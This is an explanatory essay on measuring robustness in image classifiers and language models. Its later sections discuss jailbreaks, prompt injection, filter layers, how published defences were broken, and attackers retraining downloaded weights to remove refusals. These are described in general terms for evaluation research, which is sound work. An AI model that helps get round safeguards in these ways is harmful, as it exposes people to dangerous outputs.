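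ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 70.9/88.6, or 80%, for noise and 32.2/56.5, or 57%, for brightness, so its mean corruption error is 68.5%. The invented model makes fewer errors on average but has a higher mean corruption error. AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on noise, so dividing by its errors makes each point of error on brightness count about 1.6 times as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which would turn the score into a plain average. In this example, however, that baseline would put the invented model ahead of ResNet-50.

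Newer studies have changed the baseline. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) calculates the mCE of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, relative to the least accurate model on each set of questions. That model is Gemma-3-12B on one set and Molmo2-8B on the other. An mCE of 80% on one set therefore can't be compared with an mCE of 80% on the other, or with one from 2019.

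A model can have a good mCE just because it is accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on unaltered images. Gaussian noise raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 88.6% (45.1 points) and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 70.9% (47 points). Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, which means it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy to corruption. The relative version favors weak models because they have less accuracy to lose, and a model that is wrong about every image gets a perfect score of zero.

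### Severity levels and the choice of corruptions

The severity levels form an ordinal scale, so level 4 fog is not necessarily twice as thick as level 2 fog, and level 3 fog is not necessarily as severe as level 3 blur. The corruption error still gives all five levels equal weight. Suppose one model has error rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% as fog thickens, and another has 30%, 34%, 38%, 42% and 46%. The second model has the lower average, 38% compared with 40%. If the designers had stopped at level 3, the first model would have had the lower average, 30% compared with 34%.

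Even the order of the severity levels may be right only for human eyes. Saxena and colleagues found that the mildest glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels, lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points on a set of questions called MMBench. The strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points. Mild glass blur also lowered accuracy more than heavy glass blur did. The researchers suspect this is because the models cut each image into patches, and blurring or stretching disturbs the structure within a patch while darkening leaves it intact.

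The list of corruptions can also favour particular training methods. Many methods for improving robustness add altered copies of images to the training data. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) made a second benchmark from ten corruptions, such as sparkles and checkerboards, that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new benchmark as on ImageNet-C.

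| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, which makes them look like several of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the ten new corruptions, where AutoAugment did better. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without two of the new corruptions, neither method would have beaten ordinary training by more than 0.2 points.

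### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better under distribution shift too, so part of any gain in shifted accuracy may have nothing to do with robustness. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted the shifted accuracy of 78 ordinary models against their accuracy on the standard test and fitted a line. (They first rescaled the axes to stretch the ends, near 0% and 100%.) If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x, then

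effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts an accuracy under the shift of 70% for the first and 82% for the second.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
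|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

The second model has higher accuracy under the shifted conditions but lower effective robustness. It is still the better choice for someone who needs a classifier for those conditions, because it makes fewer mistakes there. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher deciding whether to apply the first model's training method to a more accurate network.

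The same conflict occurs in practice. In one test, each model is scored on the frame it handles worst among nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network trained without it. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should raise both effective robustness and shifted accuracy.

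The prediction line also depends on which data are used as the standard test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The YFCC models appear to have greater effective robustness when ImageNet is the standard test, but the ImageNet models do when the test is YFCC. Each group does relatively badly on the data the other was trained on, which lowers its predicted accuracy on shifted data and so raises its measured effective robustness.

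For some shifts, standard and shifted accuracy don't follow a clear line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between the two for satellite and wildlife images, but weaker ones for medical tissue images and some synthetic corruptions.

### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Testing models on natural shifts requires collecting and labelling new images. If corruption scores predicted how well models perform under natural shifts, researchers could skip most of that work. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, an attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set with new photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

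The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Most methods that made models more robust to synthetic shifts gave little or no benefit on natural ones. Training on far more data sometimes helped a little. The best model lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line.

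These correlations exclude the effect of standard accuracy. A model with a good mCE usually does well on ImageNetV2 because it is usually accurate, but its standard accuracy would have been enough to predict that. Most models also had an effective robustness close to zero on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation for a corruption score to predict.

Training on synthetic alterations helps more with some other natural shifts. One such method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the synthetic and natural changes look alike, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed. They did not test this on natural images. If they are right, a test with simulated fog is reasonable evidence about real fog but poor evidence about unfamiliar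 camera angles.

### Does a distribution shift have a size?

A change to one image has a size once someone has chosen a norm. To measure a shift between two whole datasets, researchers usually have a neural network turn each image or text into a list of numbers, called features, and then compare the two clouds of points. The Fréchet distance compares their centres and spreads. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

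(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used this distance to compare ImageNet-C with LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and got about 40. The distance was about 70 for a set of stranger distortions they designed, and models were less accurate on those.

However, a larger distance doesn't always mean a larger loss. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small language models on real chatbot prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model whose training data included prompts like those in the test. On MAUVE, which measures how similar two sets of texts are from 0 to 1, two random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

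| Source of the test prompts | MAUVE similarity | Comparisons lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% |
| Another group of users | 0.61 | 87% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 88% |

By this measure, a change of users is a smaller shift than a change of period, yet the models lost twice as many comparisons when the users changed. Part of the gap arises because the rival for a later period had also trained on prompts from the earlier months, so it had more in common with the model it competed against. The rivals for users and places had no such overlap, and their opponents lost at almost the same rate in both cases, although the similarity was 0.61 in one and 0.05 in the other. A model that already loses 87% of comparisons can't do much worse, so the loss rate may hide a real difference. Distance was a better guide within one kind of shift, since the prompts became less similar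 and the models lost more often as the gap between training and test periods grew.

Statistical distances don't depend on what the model does with the data. Moving every input by 2 units along the second value doesn't change the answers of the linear classifier with weights (5, 0) from the section on adversarial distance, because that value has a weight of 0. Moving every input by 2 units along the first value shifts the data equally far from the original, but it changes every score by 10, which could reverse many answers.

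Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of blurred and noisy images and tested them on noisy ones. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the distance between the training and test data rose steadily, but the error rate stayed low until almost no noisy images were left. A few noisy examples were apparently enough for the network to learn to handle noise. Errors depended more on the distance between the test corruption and the nearest training alteration than on the overall distance between the datasets. The distance to the nearest alteration had a rank correlation of more than 0.6 with the error rate for 12 of 15 corruptions.

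### The worst-off group

Evaluators can avoid the problem of measuring distance by sorting the test data into groups and reporting the lowest accuracy in any group. The car camera from the section on failure rates, which is used in daylight, dusk and fog, does worst in fog, where it misclassifies 20% of images. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 80% both inland and on the foggy coast, although it makes far more errors overall on the coast. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below 80% if a shift only changes how common the groups are.

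This matters most when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. Suppose 99% of the cows in a dataset stand on grass, and a model learns to recognise cows by the grass. It may recognise about 99% of those cows but miss every cow on a beach. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that spurious correlations were significantly harder for image models than other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together.

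Worst-group accuracy describes only the groups that someone defined, and it holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same. The camera's 80% doesn't apply to snow, or to fog thicker than the fog in the test. The worst group is also often small. If the camera gets 40 of 50 foggy images right, its true accuracy in such fog could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Adding groups makes it more likely that one scores badly by chance. With 20 groups of 50 images and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest score will typically be around 70%.

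Computing a statistical distance requires neither groups nor correct answers, so a company can use one to detect that its users' prompts have changed before anyone has checked the model's replies. The company then has to check some replies to find out whether the change does any harm.

Average and worst-case scores can lead to quite different conclusions about the same models. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE of the nine models that Saxena and colleagues compared, at 62.9%, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B had 77.5%. Under the corruption that hurt each model most, the larger model answered 61.3% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 62.1%, which is effectively a tie on a set of 869 questions.

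### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C has become much less informative. Li and colleagues point out that models now train on vast numbers of web images, many blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so a high score may only mean that a model has seen the corruptions before. They designed LAION-C to replace it, using six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

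To find out whether the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained one model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, but fell from 99.8% to 99.2% on undistorted images. Training on a test's corruptions can therefore raise accuracy by 35 to 43 percentage points, so LAION-C will stay useful only as long as developers don't train on it.

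Li and colleagues also tested 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people still did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the image into vertical lines. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich had called image classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images.

A vision-language model can score well on robustness because it barely uses the image. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B was on average about half a point more accurate with corrupted images than with clean ones on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Half a point is fewer than three questions in their sample, so the difference may be chance. The model lost only 7.1 points when they removed the images altogether, so corrupting them could do little harm. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language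 Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) describe another way accuracy can mislead. Across 13 models, mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones, even as the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

Tests of robots show larger losses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) measures how often robot control models complete their tasks when conditions change. The model FastWAM succeeded 97.8% of the time in ordinary conditions and 70.1% when conditions changed during a task. π0.5 had a lower success rate in ordinary conditions, 93.3%, but a higher one under the changes, 73.8%. Results also depended on the kind of change. Every model still succeeded more than 46% of the time under one change in the wording of instructions, but one change in how the robot carried out its movements reduced two models to 0% and 5%.

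## The difficulty of saying what counts as an attack

Every robustness score depends on a decision about T(x), the set of altered versions of an input x that an attacker may submit. For example, if a robot fails when its instructions are reworded, the failure counts against it only if the testers decided that the new wording meant the same as the old. Ideally, T(x) would contain every altered input that has the same right answer as x, and no others. Nobody knows how to specify that set for photographs, so researchers usually set a limit on the size of the change, called a norm budget, and assume that changes within it shouldn't matter.

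### Harmless changes outside the budget

If a camera turns very slightly, the whole picture shifts by a pixel. Few people would notice, but along sharp edges some pixels go from nearly black to nearly white, so the L-infinity size of the change is close to 1, far above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. A network can therefore have high robust accuracy under that budget and still fail when the camera moves.

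In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations of angle and position for each image and counted the classifier as wrong if it misclassified any of the resulting versions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Training a network to withstand small pixel changes did not make it robust to rotations and shifts.

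Newer models do better, but how much better depends on what counts as a failure. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted ImageNet photographs by one pixel in whichever direction did the most damage. The label given by DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model, changed for about 7% of them. But many programs use the model's internal description of an image instead of a label, for example to search for similar pictures. When Shifman and Weiss used these descriptions to find the most similar picture in a set of 1,300, the one-pixel shift changed the result for about 38% of the photographs.

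One network had a mathematical guarantee that its output stays the same when a picture shifts and the column of pixels that leaves one side reappears on the other. When a real camera turns, a new column comes into view instead. In a test with these realistic shifts, the search result still changed for about one photograph in ten. The guarantee was correct, but it covered slightly different changes from those that occur in practice.

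### Changes inside the budget that alter the answer

A norm budget can also be too large. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, leaving no digit for a classifier to recognise. Researchers had nevertheless reported robustness at a budget almost as large, 0.4.

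One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 budget, trying to make each look like a different digit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. For 88% of the hand-edited digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Tramèr and colleagues gave the same images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget, and it agreed with the people on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, and the network kept its original answers as certified, but the edits had made those answers wrong.

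A program that altered digits automatically was less effective, and changed the label people gave to 37 images out of 100. On those images, an undefended network agreed with the people 51% of the time, while a network with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the same budget agreed only 8% of the time. In general, the larger the perturbations a network had learned to ignore, the worse it did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

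Photographs have the same problem at larger budgets. An L2 change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible. Most tests on photographs use much smaller budgets, so the effect on published scores is probably modest. There is still some effect, because people could no longer recognise roughly one in ten of the CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255.

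Choosing a better budget doesn't solve the problem when a harmless change is larger than one that alters the correct answer, because no budget can include the first and exclude the second. Suppose that replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes a change of size 19, and that a slight, harmless rotation of the same photograph has a size of 40. With a budget below 19, a model can pass the test and still fail on the rotated goldfinch. A budget of 40 includes the rotation, but a model then passes only if it also calls the pineapple a goldfinch.

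One could instead look for a better distance, in which pictures of the same thing are always closer together than pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given such a distance and one labelled picture of each class, a programmer could classify any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest one. There would then be no need to measure the robustness of an imperfect classifier.

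### The limits that real attackers face

Norm budgets might still be reasonable if real attackers had to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for such attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit and tried to find a realistic case of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
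|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the intended content | Sending spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

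Attackers don't always need to keep their changes small. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture has an odd border, and a spammer writes the whole message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may prefer a subtle change, but argue that one who can't succeed that way is free to try an obvious one. They took the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which was designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel (an L-infinity limit), and tested it against changes confined to the background. The digits remained legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

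They also point out that an attacker may not need to change anything. Of two CIFAR-10 networks from the section on failure rates, the ordinary one classifies 94.85% of unaltered photographs correctly and the adversarially trained one 83.83%. An attacker who submits such photographs until the network makes a mistake will need about 19 on average for the ordinary network and about 6 for the adversarially trained one. By this test the ordinary network is more robust, although it fails on every image under AutoAttack.

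Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, gives a different view in a separate passage. He argues that, for security, the share of inputs on which a model fails matters less than whether an attacker can easily find the failures, repeat them and use them against other models. He says developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect attacks. In an example he cites, one defence was worth its loss of accuracy without an attacker only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The score then depends on another assumption about the attacker, how often attacks will occur, which few developers can estimate well.

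A better defence of norm budgets is that they make progress measurable. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who popularised them wanted a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Within the budget, a tester can assume that the original label still applies, so no person has to look at the altered images. Carlini and colleagues add a reason to measure robustness that is unrelated to security. Tiny changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. Robustness is therefore a measure of progress in machine learning separate from accuracy.

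This defence justifies using norm budgets to compare training methods. It gives much less support to claims that a product is secure, because results have mostly not transferred to other problems as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues found that the most successful methods trained directly for the norm used in the test and didn't generalise to other threat models.

### When the attacker chooses the metric last

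Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the developer moves first. A benchmark's norm is known in advance, so developers train for it. Real attackers can wait until the model is finished and choose a kind of change that its developer didn't plan for. The earlier example of two linear classifiers showed that a different norm can reverse a ranking. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) go further and prove that, for some problems, a model of limited size can be robust in any one metric but not if the attacker picks the metric after the model is built.

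The proof uses an artificial problem with two classes, 0 and 1. In the simplest version, each input is three encrypted copies of its class, each with its own key. A classifier with any one key can decrypt the matching copy and read the class. Each key is an extremely long random string of ℓ bits, and part of a key is useless, so a model needs ℓ bits of storage for every key it holds.

The attacker's aim is to replace copies with encryptions of the wrong class. The metric gives each copy a price, and the attacker must spend less than 1 in total. Two copies cost 1 each, which makes them untouchable, and the third costs 1/3. There are three possible metrics, one for each choice of the cheap copy. What happens next depends on what the developer knows and how much the model can store:

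1. If the developer knows the metric before training, the model can store the key to one of the untouchable copies. It needs only ℓ bits and is always right.
2. If the developer doesn't know the metric but the model has room for 3ℓ bits, it can store all three keys and take a majority vote. The attacker can falsify only one copy, so the model is right under every metric.
3. If the developer doesn't know the metric and the model has room for only one key, the attacker sends it test inputs to find out which copy it reads. The attacker then chooses the metric in which that copy is cheap and replaces it. The model reads the wrong class every time.

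The full version has n copies instead of three, which makes the gap much larger. With 10,000 copies and 10-billion-bit keys, a 10-billion-bit model is enough if the developer knows the metric. If the attacker chooses the metric later, they can fool even a model of 2.5 × 10¹³ bits, which is 2,500 times as large. (Döttling and colleagues print a figure ten times smaller, which doesn't match their formula.) A model of limited size can't store enough of the random keys, so the attacker can always find a metric that leaves the copies it reads unprotected.

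Nobody has shown that photographs or text behave like this problem, and the result depends on an attacker who studies the finished model. If one of the three metrics in the simple version were picked at random, the model with one key would be safe two times out of three. The theorem does rule out a general method for turning robustness in a known metric into robustness in an unknown one without making the model much larger. A claim that a high score in one norm carries over to others therefore needs evidence from the particular task.

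### Attacks that developers did not train for

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, collected evidence of this kind for image classifiers. They trained 48 networks against eight types of attack and tested them on others, including deliberately placed fog and snow, warped images and changes to the way JPEG files encode a picture. For each type, they measured accuracy at six strengths and calculated

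score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies ÷ sum of the best accuracies from networks trained against that attack)

A score of 100 means that a network does as well as specialised training could make it. The table shows results on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column is the average over six attacks that were not used to train any of these networks.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Score, L-infinity attack | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
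|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against L-infinity attacks clearly helped against unforeseen ones, more than doubling the average score even at the largest budget. But raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the L-infinity score by 17 points while lowering the average on unforeseen attacks by almost 5. A developer who compared these two networks only by L-infinity score would have chosen the one that was weaker, on average, against unforeseen attacks. The best network trained on L2 attacks achieved only about half of what specialised training could.

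An attack stops being unforeseen once it is part of a public benchmark. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on the six attacks in theirs, but they can't enforce this, and real attackers may use others. The average score across the six is better evidence than a score on one familiar attack, because it covers attacks outside the training conditions. It can't give the probability that the next new attack will succeed, since nobody knows how to draw a random sample from attacks that don't exist yet.

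### Language models and the definition of harm

For text, researchers have no accepted measure of distance. Inserting "not" into a medical instruction adds one word and reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may change every word and preserve the meaning. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed.

Jailbreaks create a more basic difficulty. Image researchers needed to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a cat for a dog could otherwise remove the cat, and "dog" might then be correct. But a chatbot should never give instructions for a chemical weapon, whatever the user types. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful bound on the attacker's input, and researchers almost always let attackers submit anything.

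A definition of a successful attack has to exclude some harmful outputs. If a user supplies a harmful text and the model repeats it, the user has learned nothing. Most people would not call this a successful attack, but a rule that counts every harmful output would include it. Rando and colleagues find no general standard for which inputs are valid or new, so each team of testers has to set its own rule.

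The threat model must also define harm, which has no formal definition. A wrong label on a photograph is wrong regardless of who checks it, but whether an answer about bomb-making is harmful depends on whether the instructions would work, which Rando and colleagues note is hard for non-experts to judge. Answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Testers often use another language model to judge harm, and its errors affect the score.

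Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write that views of harm vary with culture and personal values, and that developers train their models to follow different policies. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models do so without any attack because nobody trained them to refuse.

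Suppose a benchmark has 80 requests about weapons and 20 for copyrighted text. Model A's developer wants it to refuse both kinds, and attacks succeed on 10% of each, so its attack success rate is 10%. Model B's developer wants it to refuse only the weapons requests, and attacks succeed on 5% of those. Model B answers all 20 copyright requests, as intended, but the benchmark counts those answers as successful attacks. Model B's overall rate is therefore (4 + 20)/100, or 24%, so it appears more than twice as vulnerable as Model A even though its safeguards against weapons requests are harder to break. Reporting each kind of harm separately, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend, would show that Model B is less vulnerable on weapons requests.

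### Is evaluation getting harder?

In a 2026 conference paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues argue that these problems make robustness harder to measure for language models than it was for image classifiers, where progress was already slow. For images, a tester could write the attacker's goal as a formula and let a computer search for the worst case. For language models, no formula captures "harmful", and the search has to run through sequences of words instead of smoothly adjustable pixels. Testers have also lost a way to catch faulty tests. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always be able to fool a classifier, so a test in which this attacker fails must contain a mistake. According to Schwinn and colleagues, attacks on language models often fail without considerable human effort even when there is no limit on the input,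 so a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

One published reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to tell cats from dogs. Rando and colleagues answer that developers still can't list the outputs to avoid, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. Schwinn and colleagues see another advantage for defenders in the recognisable meaning of harmful requests and answers. Filters that detect it have produced strong results, whereas attempts to detect altered images mostly failed.

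Others reply that newer models are harder to attack, as the rising attack times in the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest. The complaint that worst-case security has barely improved could still be right, because an attack can take longer and still succeed. But the paper's title is too strong if making attacks harder counts as progress.

Both papers recommend studying smaller, clearly defined problems. For example, Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether attackers can make a model use slurs, which software can detect easily, or reveal a secret key that it should release only after a particular hidden input. They acknowledge that success on such tasks could create a false sense of security. People have broken leading models with simple changes of wording that automatic attacks had missed.

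Researchers are repeating the argument about norm budgets with language models. Tramèr and Carlini helped to show that an image classifier's certificate could guarantee a wrong answer, and both are among the researchers who now want language models to have something as well defined as a norm budget. These positions are consistent, because a simple task can show which of two defences works better on that task, as the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does. Researchers need such comparisons to improve defences, but judging whether a chatbot is safe to release requires attackers who can try anything.

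### Where the system ends

A threat model also has to specify what is under attack. A commercial chatbot usually consists of a language model, filters that check requests and answers, and software that detects suspicious accounts. Suppose attackers can get a harmful answer from the model alone on 20% of requests, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. The complete product then gives a harmful answer on 1% of requests. Both percentages are correct, but comparing one company's 20% with another's 1% might mean comparing a bare model with a complete product. The 1% figure holds only if attackers can't steer the model towards answers that the filter misses.

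Outsiders often can't tell which part of a product stopped an attack. Schwinn and colleagues describe how some commercial models became resistant to a well-known set of attacks soon after it was published in 2023. The developers might have made the models more robust or added a filter for those attacks, which would do little against new ones. Companies also update their services without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period.

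Rando and colleagues agree that layers of protection have clear benefits for users, but warn that complicated and secret systems prevent rigorous testing. The complete product is the right thing to test for a customer, who will use all of it, but a researcher who wants to know whether a training method works has to turn the filters off. A single test can serve both purposes only if it reports the two results separately.

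What counts as an attack changes again when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters, so the 1% no longer applies. The 20% may not apply either, because the attacker can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Testers of image classifiers never allowed retraining, since an attacker could use it to teach the classifier wrong labels. For a downloadable chatbot it is a realistic threat, and Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities as long as it still provides the dangerous information. Evaluators then have to consider changes to the weights as well as to the input, so they have far more possibilities to search and can more easily miss a successful attack.

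Even a test of the complete product covers only part of its life cycle. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks at every stage from data collection to retraining. An attacker may tamper with the training data, steal the finished model, extract private information from it, or cause so many false alarms that the system becomes useless. A spam filter that blocks every message lets no spam through, and a chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but neither is usable. A score for resistance to harmful requests therefore needs to come with a measure of how well the system handles legitimate ones.

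### What a score has to state

The table compares a typical CIFAR-10 score with an invented chatbot test. For an image classifier, a few words are enough to state the conditions in Dreossi and colleagues' definition and the attacker's access to the model. For a chatbot, there is no useful measure of distance from an original input, so the other entries have to be more detailed.

| What to state | CIFAR-10 classifier | Chatbot |
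|---|---|---|
| System | One network with fixed weights | Version sold on 1 November, with filters on and account bans off |
| Attacker's access | Full access to the weights | Messages and replies only |
| Permitted inputs | L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 to test images | Any text, except text that already contains the answer |
| Attacker's resources | The standard AutoAttack settings | Ten specialists with 40 hours each, free to adapt to the replies |
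| Failure | Any wrong label | An answer that two chemists independently consider useful for making a weapon |
| Cases tested | The CIFAR-10 test set | 100 requests that the chatbot refuses when asked directly |
| Performance without attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Share of legitimate chemistry questions answered correctly |
| Result | 75% of images still correct | Specialists succeed on 2 of 100 requests |

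These entries let a reader judge whether the result applies to a particular use. The 2% is relevant to a company that plans to offer the same version of the chatbot with the same filters. It is almost no guide to what someone could do with downloaded weights, or what a group could do if it spent six months on a single request.

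## Whether a test measures the model or the tester

Even a score reported with all of these conditions depends on how good the testers were. If ten specialists get harmful answers to 2 requests out of 100, the chatbot has at least two weaknesses. Other testers, or the same ten with more time or better tools, might get harmful answers to some of the remaining 98.

The result depends on which attacks the testers tried, as it does for an image classifier's accuracy under attack. A better attack could show that the system is weaker than the test found. Proofs such as certified radii cover every permitted change, but few systems have them.

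### Defences that later attacks overturned

Developers have often judged a defence to be strong because the attack they tested it with was weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. They defeated six completely and one partly. The two that held up both used forms of adversarial training.

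Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The inventors of these defences already knew about the problem and had tried to use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test, but they had missed the ones that worked.

The same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. (In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read for its user, such as a web page.) Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the original reports gave failure rates near zero.

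Only two of these 34 defences held up fully, but that isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, chose their thirteen partly because they were instructive. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) similarly concludes from a survey of attacks on computer vision that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of performance against real attackers.

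### How much a failed attack shows

A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tester would have succeeded if the model had a weakness.

Suppose 90 out of 100 new defences are breakable and 10 are sound. A tester who can break 30% of the breakable ones will defeat 27 and pass the other 73. Of those 73, 63 are breakable, so a defence that passes still has an 86% chance of being breakable. A better tester, who can break 90% of the breakable ones, passes only 19 defences, of which 9 are breakable, so the chance falls to 47%. If only half of the new defences were breakable, the chance with the better tester would be 9%.

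A low measured failure rate is weak evidence of robustness when the tester is weak or when most similar defences have failed before, but it can be quite strong evidence otherwise. People who defend robustness scores can reasonably reply that testers have improved, and there are several ways to improve them further.

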